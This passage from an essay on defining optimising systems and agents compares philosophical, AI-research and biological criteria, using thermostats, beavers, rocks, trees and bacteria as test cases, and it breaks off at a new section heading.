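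This resembles Flint's retargetability, but it measures the length of a description instead of the physical size of a change. It also doesn't require recovery from disturbances, so the elimination program can qualify. The program will minimise any other function of the same bowl-like form if its numbers are changed, but it would be useless for a function with many valleys. It is unclear whether that is a wide enough variety. The thermostat is also borderline. Its switch will keep a water tank full if a float replaces the temperature sensor and a valve replaces the heater.

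A reader objected that a chess program made entirely of chess-specific rules would not meet the critic's definition, since nobody could easily adapt it to draughts, and that the critic had actually defined a *general* optimiser. The critic answered that if the program contains a planning or search algorithm, we can keep that part and replace the rest. Most chess programs therefore meet the definition, but one that plays only from fixed rules does not. The definition would also include an enormous collection of tricks, one for each objective, which the critic accepted because anything so versatile would probably be dangerous.

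### Five kinds of agent

The textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig don't look for one dividing line. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, summarise the five kinds of agent that the two distinguish:

| Kind | How it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies fixed rules to what it senses now | A thermostat |
| Model-based reflex | Also uses a simple internal model | A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been |
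| Goal-based | Predicts whether an action would achieve a goal | A robot taxi that looks for a route that arrives on time |
| Utility-based | Scores the possible outcomes and picks the best action | A taxi that weighs time, cost and comfort |
| Learning | Improves with experience | Any of the above, with learning added |

A chess program that scores positions is utility-based. The elimination program is an agent only if reading equations counts as sensing and printing an answer counts as acting. If so, it is a simple reflex agent, like the thermostat. The ball has no sensors, so it falls outside the scheme. That makes the scheme convenient for people who design machines, but it leaves the ball unclassified.

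Adlam and colleagues want a stricter definition, close to the utility-based agent. Their agent builds a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of different actions, and can reliably take the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent is choosing between walking to work and taking the bus. There is an 80 per cent chance of rain, and the agent values exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and 5 in the dry, which gives an expected utility of −3, so the agent takes the bus if that is worth more than −3.

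They use this definition to argue that no purely quantum system can be an agent. Comparing actions requires a copy of the model for each action, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it shows that a narrow definition can support arguments that a broader one can't, since this one wouldn't apply to a system that merely follows a rule without comparing actions.

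They also consider an agent that has no model and looks up every action in a table. They argue that this is impractical in a complex world, because the table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and goals. They cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to carry out long, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model. If so, the table for noughts and crosses is a poor guide to powerful AI systems. But a system could have a good model without using it to compare actions, so the proof doesn't show that such systems must search.

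### Learning which world one is in

Vanessa Kosoy objected in her review of *The ground of optimization* that "optimisation risks" would have to include pandemics and global warming. She sums up agency as optimisation plus learning, because an agent can steer towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of many possible worlds it is in. She finds the same idea in reinforcement learning theory and in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a system's performance over many environments.

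Her list of unwanted risks also includes vacuum collapse, a hypothetical disaster in which a particle accelerator triggers a change in the state of empty space, and the change spreads as a growing bubble. Unlike the bubble, an AI system might find out how people are trying to stop it.

Suppose an installer connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater by mistake. When the room is cold, an ordinary thermostat will switch the cooler on and make the room colder. A thermostat that could learn would run the machine for ten minutes, measure whether the room got warmer, and choose its rule accordingly, so it would work with either a heater or a cooler.

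The proposals sort the three test systems as follows:

| Proposal | Thermostat | Chess program that searches | Elimination program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Yes | Yes, against a much weaker player | No, if it runs once |
| Internal search under an explicit objective | No | Yes | No |
| Selection | No | Yes, in its model | No |
| Control | Yes | Yes, in the game | Only as a limiting case |
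| Solves an optimisation problem | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes its surroundings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works for a reason that generalises | Arguably | Yes | For similar functions |
| Optimisation plus learning | No | Usually not | No |

The chess program does worst on learning. Each opponent is in a sense a different world, but many programs play the same way against every opponent and beat nearly all of them without learning anything about them. Kosoy could reply that the rules of chess never change, so there is little to learn.

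A learner has to behave differently once it has found out which world it is in. Working in many worlds isn't enough to count as learning. A metal bar reaches an even temperature whether it is made of copper or iron, but it learns nothing about which metal it is.

Flint could also describe the learning thermostat in his own terms. If the configuration space includes how the installer connected the wires, the learner has a larger basin of attraction than the ordinary thermostat, because it reaches 20 °C from both arrangements. Learning therefore makes a difference under the broad definition, but the definition can't distinguish it from anything else that enlarges a basin. This is a reason to add learning as a further condition. Kosoy goes further and wants to start from the agent, because she thinks the difficulty lies in learning, particularly in defining it without separating the agent from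 the world.

She also doubts that any AI systems belong to Flint's middle class, which contains optimising systems that are not goal-directed agents. His example is a tree, which isn't an AI system. She agrees that people can build dangerous systems without designing them as agents, but thinks this is because agency can arise anyway. The square-root program would fit the middle class if we were willing to call it AI. The Johns Hopkins commenter noticed a related oddity, that Flint places optimising systems within the class of AI systems, which would seem to make every thermostat an AI.

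Requiring learning may not exclude everything Kosoy wants to exclude. A population of bacteria can become resistant to a drug it has never encountered, which looks rather like finding out what kind of world it is in. We also often can't tell from a system's success whether it has learned. A learning thermostat and an ordinary one behave alike in a correctly wired room, except during the learner's ten-minute trial, so somebody has to swap the wires to distinguish them reliably.

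## Tests that separate agents from other optimising systems

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. He contrasted two ways of making predictions. In the *physical stance*, we work from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *intentional stance*, we expect the thing to do what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. The physical stance is better for predicting where a thrown stone will land. We can't practically use it to predict whether a friend will come to dinner, but we can predict that quite well from knowing that the friend is hungry and remembers the invitation.

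This suggests defining agents as the optimising systems that we predict better by talking about goals. AI researchers have turned the idea into several exact tests, which disagree about simple cases. A thermostat and its room fit the broad definition of an optimising system, as do a beaver and the stream it dams. A pipe and a rock that happens to be the right size to block it fit the definition only if the current would carry the rock back after someone pushed it out.

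### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of what a system sensed and did, and compare two kinds of explanation for it. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Every hypothesis gives the observed behaviour some probability. If D is the average over the device hypotheses, A is the average over the agent hypotheses, and we begin by thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

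probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
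|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The last result shows a weakness in the method. Guessing blindly among the four possible moves predicts the random path about 20 times better than the device hypotheses do, so neither kind of explanation is any good. The method still classifies the triangle as a device because it allows only two answers.

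The result also depends on which hypotheses we include. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test favours the device explanation if we assume that agents keep the same goal throughout, but strongly favours the agent explanation if we allow them to change goals occasionally.

Following Dennett, Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". A system that reacts without planning can still look very much like an agent. Their example is the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short. The beaver is probably an agent too, because a rule for every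 stick and leak would be much longer than "it wants a pond". But if it only piled sticks wherever the water sounded loudest, it would be closer to the thermostat.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. The formulas for the grid support this objection. Suppose we treat the rock as able to move left, move right or stay put each minute, and consider three goals, each best served by a different one of these actions. If the rock stays put for *T* minutes, D is 2 ÷ ((T + 1)(T + 2)) and A is very nearly 1 ÷ (3(T + 1)). The odds that it is an agent are therefore about (T + 2) to 6, which rises from nearly 4 to 1 after 20 minutes to 240 to 1 after a day.

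This happens because the device hypotheses initially allow any mixture of the three moves, while an agent hypothesis leaves open only how often the rock makes mistakes. Most observers know that rocks don't move by themselves. If we add this as a device hypothesis and give it even a tenth of the total weight on device hypotheses, the rock is classified as a device. So the objection is sound for an observer who doesn't know this about rocks, but not for most observers.

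We could avoid choosing hypotheses by allowing every possible computer program as a device and giving longer programs less weight. But one such program works out the best move for a goal and makes it, so any agent would also count as a device, with a fixed extra penalty. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well. They worry that everything may then look like an agent, so they propose penalising complicated goals more heavily, for example by doubling the penalty. The border between agents and devices therefore depends on the size of the penalty we choose.

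### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, the rule linking what it senses to what it does, if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go three times out of four and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and otherwise on the left. Heading right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for heading left.

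Now suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Heading left now gives the better chance of cheese, at 70 per cent. If the mouse switches to heading left after enough trials, it was choosing a direction because of where that direction led.

The response must also disappear when the action no longer has any effect. A toy mouse containing a magnet might turn towards a metal cheese tin wherever someone put the tin. But it would turn just as much if turning had no effect on where it ended up, so it isn't turning in order to reach the tin.

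The rock fails, since it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The thermostat fails too, because it would keep the same rule if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat many AI systems the same way. A system's policy is usually fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

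We could test whether a beaver is an agent by running a pipe through its dam, so that adding sticks to the top no longer raises the water. A beaver that learns to plug the pipe passes, because it has changed its policy. If it just keeps building the dam higher, the individual beaver fails, although natural selection might have given beavers other habits in a world full of pipes. An advantage of this test is that we have to observe the beaver to learn the result, and can't settle it by thinking about the word "agent".

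Including the creation process, though, has the odd consequence that identical objects can get different results. If a plumber picked a rock to stop a leak, the rock and plumber together pass the test, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. An identical rock that rolled into an identical pipe fails. The difference may matter for deciding who is liable for a flood, but it doesn't help predict what either rock will do next.

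Whether a system passes also depends on what we count as its policy. The learning thermostat described earlier seems to pass, but it fails if we say its policy was always "try the machine, then use whichever rule warms the room", because that policy never changes. MacDermott and colleagues make a formal version of this objection. Kenton's method needs someone to label certain variables as *mechanisms*, meaning the rules by which other variables behave, but it doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. In a simple mouse example, the method finds an agent only when the labels are included, though the causes and effects are essentially the same either way.

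Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables affects what counts as a decision. They also show that their procedure can miscount agents. If a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent.

Still, the test identifies which part of an optimising system is the agent, which Flint's definition leaves open. Kenton and colleagues considered using Flint's idea of retargetability to find the agent, but changing almost any part of a system changes its results. If a system passes their test, we should also expect it to look for another route when we block one and it has a chance to find out, at least when the change resembles those it adapted to before.

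### Scoring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. We choose which variable to treat as the system's decision and which utility function it might be pursuing. For each average utility that the system could achieve, we find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of models, from a perfect maximiser down to one that acts at random, and even to one that does as badly as possible. We then take whichever model best predicts the system:

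score = average of ln(probability the model gave to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

If the system makes several decisions, we add up the scores for each decision. The second term is what we would get by guessing uniformly, so the score measures how much the goal improves on guessing.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

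A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly also scores 0.69 per decision. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat makes the wrong choice every time and still scores 0.69, because a system that reliably does the worst thing is as predictable as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be made negative, but they keep the simpler version. In either version, the thermostat with the heater scores as high as a perfect mouse, even though it would fail Kenton's test.

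A beaver that mends a leak on nine nights out of ten, and otherwise leaves it alone, scores 0.37. Now suppose we describe its options in more detail, so that it can put a stick in any of 100 places. If it chooses the leak nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the other places at random, it scores about 3.8. Having more options allows stronger evidence of a goal, so these scores can't rank the beaver against the thermostat unless we describe their options in a comparable way.

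The rock scores zero if staying put is its only option. But if we again pretend it could also move left or right, it always takes the one action that blocks the water, so it gets the maximum score of 1.10.

| Test | What we need to know | Rock | Thermostat | Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | What it sensed and did, and which explanations to compare | Device, if we know that rocks don't move by themselves | Borderline | Agent, unless a short rule covers its behaviour |
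| Kenton and colleagues | What it does when its actions have new effects, and sometimes how it was made | Not an agent, unless we include someone who chose it | Not an agent alone, but one with its designers | Agent, if it finds another way to stop the water |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How it behaves, and what other behaviour would lead to | 0, or 1.10 if we invent options for it | 0.69 | 0.37 with two options |

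MacDermott and colleagues ran small experiments on a grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell almost to zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. This second drop suits a test for agents, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

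They also list serious limits. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score if its goal can be about its own actions, so a language model would appear to have the goal of printing whatever it prints. They avoid this by considering only goals about other variables, such as the state of the surroundings. The score also reflects only the situations in which we observed the system, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

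None of these tests defines a sub-class of optimising systems by itself, because none requires the system to recover from a disturbance. The mouse on the ice makes only one move, so it can't correct the result if somebody then puts it in the wrong square, yet it can still count as an agent. A true sub-class would have to require both agency and recovery.

### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition behind MacDermott's measure of goal-directedness is too permissive, because it makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. Their example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one that pursues cheese as well as it can. But the measure gives either mouse a score of zero, as MacDermott and colleagues proved it must when a system can't affect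 the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. It would be at least as fair to call all of that behaviour equally undirected, since it all scores zero.

But a hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty maze also scores zero for cheese, much as the broad definition misses a person hunting for a pin that isn't there. To find out what the mouse wants, we would have to watch it in a maze with cheese.

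In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how we formalise the case, but it seems clearer than that, because if every policy yields the same utility, the only model left is uniform guessing and the score is zero. Under the broad definition, the mouse and the hole together are still an optimising system, since every starting point leads to the same end. The measure therefore excludes the kind of system that a test for agents should exclude.

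The objection about groups is stronger. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and each chooses its direction partly by guessing what the other will do. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the standard method of calculation doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways round this, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could soon score a crowded market, but the difficulty of the calculation doesn't make the mice's goals a matter of opinion.

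Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, since many sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the weights determine everything such a network does. If the networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, the weights must contain that difference in some form, and the experiment shows only that these programs failed to find it.

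Some researchers would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first deciding what goals the systems have. They still accept the existing measures in suitable settings, as long as the assumptions are stated openly. Simulations are a sensible way to look for dangerous behaviour. But persistence is close to what the broad definition already requires, and an observer who reports it has to say what the system persisted in doing.

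### Setting a minimum

Some researchers would rather set a minimum that anything must meet to count as an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, base theirs on how a system processes information, because they think behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, for example. They divide systems into three classes:

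| Class | How the system turns input into output | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| I | Without memory, and without changing the kind of information | A simple reflex, an on/off thermostat |
| II | By a fixed rule that can depend on past inputs | Some electronic components with memory, a "bang-bang" thermostat |
| III | By a rule that changes with the system's own past outputs | Networks of living neurons |

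They argue that a system must be Class III to be an agent, but that not every Class III system is one. The beaver meets this requirement and the thermostat doesn't, which matches most people's intuitions.

However, the scheme classifies the thermostat inconsistently. "Bang-bang" is an engineers' term for on/off control, so much the same device appears in both Class I and Class II. By the scheme's definition, we should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from some noise. But if all we know is that a heater is on, we can't tell whether the room is at 5 degrees or 15. The "thermostat" in the simulation switches on and off at regular intervals, like a timer, regardless of its input.

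The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe the system. Kagan and colleagues' example of Class III is a single electronic component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity by a fixed formula. If we include the sensitivity in the component's state, the whole component follows one fixed rule and belongs in Class II. They use the same reasoning to put a simpler component in Class II, because its response changes but the law behind the response doesn't. This dependence on description is hard to reconcile with their rejection of the view that agency depends on a frame of reference.

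One of the adjustments that puts the component in Class III is negative feedback, which keeps its average internal state near a target. The component passes the test with a mechanism much like a thermostat inside it, even though a thermostat on its own fails.

A threshold somewhere around adaptation makes sense, because a system that changes its own rule may get past a safeguard designed for the old rule. But Class III doesn't require the change to help the system achieve anything. If a thermostat's switch wears a little with every click, so that it comes on later and later, the thermostat would reach Class III because its rule changes with its own past outputs, even though the wear makes it work worse. We could also set the threshold higher, by requiring the rule for changing the rule to change too. Kagan and colleagues allow for further levels like this, but say that their minimum doesn't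 need them.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements, each at least partly present:

- perception of the situation
- intent, or standing commitments
- a way of weighing what matters here and now in the light of those commitments
- constraints on what the system may do
- feedback that revises the other four

A thermostat has a sensor, a set point and feedback that controls the heater, but it does not qualify as an agent because it has no mechanism for weighing one concern against another.

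Ferreira includes this kind of weighing because the goal is to build personal assistants that stay with someone all day. Such an assistant might notice an urgent fault at the user's workplace, some messages about a school event, and a warning that the user hasn't moved for hours. It then has to decide what to mention now and what to leave until later. A system that can't do this would be a poor assistant, but that doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

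The other elements also fit assistants better than animals. Ferreira says even an autonomous agent has an owner, who can shut it down, and that its constraints come from outside norms and its own commitments. A wild beaver has no owner, and it is hard to say what norms it follows. The paper is a theoretical proposal without experiments, so it offers no evidence that anything else changes when a system acquires the fifth element.

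Much also depends on how little counts as "partly present". A thermostat that lets the room cool when electricity is expensive, turns the heat back up if the pipes might freeze, never exceeds a power limit, and learns how quickly the house warms seems to have all five elements to some extent. Ferreira gives a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent, so that program must have them to some extent too. If scoring positions in a game counts as weighing what matters, it is hard to see why comparing the heating bill with the risk of frozen pipes does not.

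## Organisms and evolving populations

None of these tests depends on whether a system is alive. Some philosophers and biologists think life matters a great deal, because a tree has goals of its own, while a thermostat's goal belongs to its owner. If they are right, organisms may form a natural sub-class of optimising systems.

### Flint's tree

Flint imagines a single tree in a sealed region 100 metres across, with fertile soil at the bottom and suitable air above. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached its maximum size, with as many branches and leaves as it can support. (Trees can't grow forever, partly because it is difficult to move sugars up and down the trunk.) The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree in it, including one with only a seed in the ground.

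The tree still reaches full size if someone moves the soil around or removes leaves or branches. Flint adds that a tree cut at the base will grow a new trunk. This is true of hazels and willows, but most pines die, so the edge of the basin depends on the species. It also depends on where the damage is. Most trees survive losing a patch of bark, but removing a narrow ring of bark from around the trunk usually kills them, because sugar from the leaves can no longer reach the roots.

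The region can't be completely sealed, because a tree starves without light. Assuming an outside power supply, as Flint suggests, solves this problem. Ordinary air in a box that size contains only about 200 kilograms of carbon, enough for roughly 400 kilograms of dry wood, so a large tree would also need carbon dioxide from decaying matter in the soil.

Flint considers two candidates for the part that optimises. One is natural selection, but that acted on the tree's ancestors and isn't what makes this tree grow. The other is the tree's DNA, which stays the same throughout its life. Nahas recounts that the biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar view of organisms in general, announcing in 1974 that a genetic program explains why they pursue goals. Flint objects that every cell has its own copy of the DNA, so damaging a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without a cell to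 read it and a tree to supply the cell with water and energy.

The tree has parts that direct its growth for a while, but none that we could single out as the optimiser. In many species, the leading shoot produces a hormone that holds back the shoots below it, but if someone cuts it off, a lower shoot takes over.

### What a thermostat lacks

*Self-maintenance* is the activity by which a system keeps up the conditions of its own existence. A tree's leaves, for example, make the sugar from which the tree grows roots, and the roots supply the water that the leaves need. A thermostat keeps a room warm but does not maintain itself, so if its wires corrode, someone has to replace them.

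Immanuel Kant used a tree to illustrate his view that each part of an organism is both a means and an end for the other parts. Nahas traces to Kant's work a distinction between extrinsic purpose, which a knife gets from its maker or user, and intrinsic purpose, which organisms have through their own activity.

Self-maintenance also separates the tree from a ball in a valley. The ball reaches equilibrium and stays there, whereas an organism in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. Barandiaran (2025) argues in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place of equilibria in self-maintaining systems.

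Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give three conditions for being an agent.

The first is **individuality**, which means that the system itself has to mark the boundary between it and its surroundings, so that the boundary isn't just an observer's choice. More exactly, the system must be a network of processes in which each process depends on and supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if cut off from the rest. If this works, it settles one choice that the broad definition leaves to the describer.

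The second is **asymmetry of interaction**, which means that the system acts on its surroundings and isn't merely pushed around by them. This is hard to define in terms of energy. A gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, but it is still doing something. Statistics don't help much either, because someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives off it move in nearly the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore start with two equations, in which S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings:

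dS/dt = F(S, E)  and  dE/dt = G(S, E)

These are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. An agent can also change some of the conditions, *p*, under which the two interact:

Δp = H(S)

For the diver, *p* includes having solid ground underfoot. The diver changes that by pushing off, and gravity then causes the fall, so the agent needn't be changing *p* all the time. The weakness, which the paper admits, is that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state.

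The third condition is that the system acts according to **norms of its own**. An animal can fail to feed itself, and this failure affects whether it survives, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease meets the first two conditions during a tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm, so it isn't an action. A kitten has a norm because it needs to stay warm, but when its mother warms it, the mother is the one acting.

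### Four test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues say that a bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, changes how it rotates its flagella (the filaments that propel it), and so reaches the food that keeps it alive. They specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism and leave open what to say about reflexes that work independently of the rest of the body.

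The candle flame is surprisingly hard to exclude. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning vapour produces more heat. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame arguably has individuality. It also alters its own fuel supply, because many modern wicks curl into the hottest part of the flame and burn away at the tip, which keeps them short. But the flame didn't make the wick, and it doesn't behave any differently when it is about to go out.

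A virus is an inert particle outside a cell, with no internal processes to maintain, and it relies on a cell's machinery to copy it. Yet a virus can meet the broad definition, since the separated parts of a tobacco mosaic virus will reassemble in a test tube. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium as a fox pursues a hare. This is a poor example, because phages can't swim and drift until they bump into a bacterium.

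| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Its own norms | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming to food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candle flame | Arguably | Doubtful | No | No |
| Virus outside a cell | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No, its parts don't sustain each other | Yes, it switches the heater | No, its owner sets the dial | No |

A tree passes this test for agency because, for example, it closes the pores in its leaves in dry weather, which reduces water loss. This moves it out of Flint's middle category of optimising systems that aren't agents. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is enough for agency, at least where an organism has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings.

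An organism's goals may not be its own in every sense. Navel oranges have no seeds, so growers propagate the trees by grafting. The trees exist to serve the growers' purposes, but they maintain themselves as well as any wild tree. The third condition therefore has to be about whether the system's own survival depends on meeting the norm, rather than where the goal came from.

Even then, survival doesn't explain everything organisms do. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they die soon afterwards, while males kept away from females live longer. This mating hardly counts as an action if actions have to help maintain the animal. Nahas's account suits this case better, because it says an agent pursues a whole way of life made up of activities that fit together over its life cycle.

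### From one tree to a population

Mayr thought that natural selection produces and modifies the genetic program over many generations, and that the program guides each organism's development. Even if he was right, development and selection are different processes with different target sets.

Suppose the trees in a wood are either short or tall, and every two neighbours share 10 units of light. Two short trees get 5 each. When a tall tree stands beside a short one, the tall tree gets 8 and the short one gets 2, but growing tall uses up 2 units, so the tall tree is left with 6. Two tall trees get 5 each and are left with 3. Whatever its neighbour's height, a tree does better by being tall. If height is inherited and trees with more light leave more seedlings, the wood will eventually be almost all tall.

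| | Growth of one tree | Selection for height |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The tree's size and shape | The share of trees that are tall |
| Target set | Full-grown shapes | Nearly all the trees are tall |
| Basin | Any viable tree or seed | Any mixture that includes tall trees |
| A disturbance it survives | Someone cuts off a branch | Someone plants more short trees |

This population is an optimising system, but its target isn't the best outcome for the trees. They would average 5 units each if they were all short, and they end up with 3.

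Selection doesn't always have a target like this. Male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third, so each becomes common in turn. In the simplest model, a disturbance moves the population into a different cycle, and it never returns to the old one. The population therefore doesn't meet the broad definition, for the same reason that Flint's satellite doesn't.

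The Johns Hopkins commenter suggested that the target set for natural selection on a whole planet could be the arrangements of living things in which their kinds and numbers stay roughly constant. The configuration space is every arrangement of the planet's matter, and the basin is every arrangement that includes living things. If a predator becomes so effective that it eats all its prey, it dies out too, and the remaining species settle into a new balance.

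She pointed out that many balances are possible, like low points on a bumpy surface, and that none has to be "best". So it is wrong to say that natural selection optimised for intelligence. Life on Earth happened to fall into a valley that includes intelligence, and may not have reached the bottom, since humans could be the predator that destroys itself. She also thought the word "optimise" had caused a lot of trouble when people applied it to human races, and to humans and other animals.

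Her warning is sound, but the target is too easy to meet. "The numbers have stopped changing" is much like "the billiard balls are at rest", because it describes whatever state the system settles in. Numbers could also level off without natural selection, if species competed but none evolved. And no such balance has lasted over hundreds of millions of years, since nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct. The suggestion works better for a particular lake over a few decades than for a planet.

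### Has "agency" become too loose?

Biologists are having a similar debate about whether the broad term "agency" is useful. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticise colleagues who say that all organisms are agents and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this. They argue that an organism's goals are either adaptations, which natural selection explains, or mental representations, which only some animals have. On this view, a general concept of agency explains nothing further.

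They also reject the idea that a goal is whatever a system robustly tends towards, which is very close to the broad definition. Animals and plants reliably tend towards death, and gravity keeps most of them near the ground, but biologists learn nothing by calling these outcomes goals. Similarly, saying that the body pursues healing doesn't explain why a wound heals, since it doesn't predict when healing will fail.

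Ball thinks they have mistaken agency for a rival explanation, when the word names a phenomenon. In his view, agency is as real as melting, which is real even though we can explain it in terms of molecules. Natural selection gives organisms the ability to pursue goals, but it doesn't explain how a hare decides which way to run. That is a good reply to the claim that selection leaves nothing to explain. But biologists don't yet have an agreed way to check for agency, whereas anyone can check whether ice has melted.

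Others defend stronger or weaker versions of the idea. Rosslenbroich and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that her view is testable and involves nothing spooky. In the same article, the philosopher Samir Okasha says that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for an organism's ability to respond differently to different conditions. Bourrat and Barron (2026) take a more practical view in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They say that goal-based explanations can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses, but risk leaving things out.

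López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to repair the concept by dividing it. They agree that returning to a preferred state isn't enough, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do it. They separate four conditions, each with its own way of failing:

| Condition | What the system does | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Makes and renews the structures it needs to continue | Order that depends on structures it didn't make |
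| Goal-directedness | Steers towards states in which it can survive | Settling into equilibrium, or serving a goal that somebody else assigned |
| Agency | Uses its own anticipation of the future to change how it deals with its surroundings | Fixed feedback between variables that somebody else chose |
| Open-endedness | Creates new ways of sensing, acting or valuing | Adjusting settings within a fixed range of options |

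The second row excludes both the ball and the thermostat, for different reasons. The conditions aren't a sequence of stages that every system goes through, and things that can reproduce only inside a host, such as viruses, are a side case.

A researcher would test for autonomy by disabling one of the structures a system relies on and seeing whether the system restores or replaces it. This is the perturbation test from the broad definition, applied to the system's own parts. A tree passes because it regrows lost leaves, unlike a thermostat, which stays broken if it loses its sensor.

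López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose several measures. One looks at a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into a response, and gives each a weight according to how much the system's survival depends on it:

score = weight of working interpreters that the system maintains itself ÷ total weight of interpreters

A bacterium makes its own receptors, so it should score close to 1. A thermostat maintains none of its parts, so it scores 0, if it can be scored at all. A person whose pacemaker made up a tenth of the total weight would score 0.9, though nobody would think the operation had made them less of an agent. The paper says no single measure is sufficient.

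To measure anticipation, researchers ask how much better they can predict a system's future survival once they know its internal state, and how much worse the system does when they disrupt that state without causing general damage. A learning thermostat that starts heating before its owner wakes could do well on a version of this test that measured room temperature instead of survival, but it would still fail on self-maintenance.

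López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their programme as preliminary. They only partly answer DiFrisco and Gawne, because they specify what would count against calling something an agent but haven't yet shown that using the term helps biologists discover anything they would otherwise miss.

### The chess program

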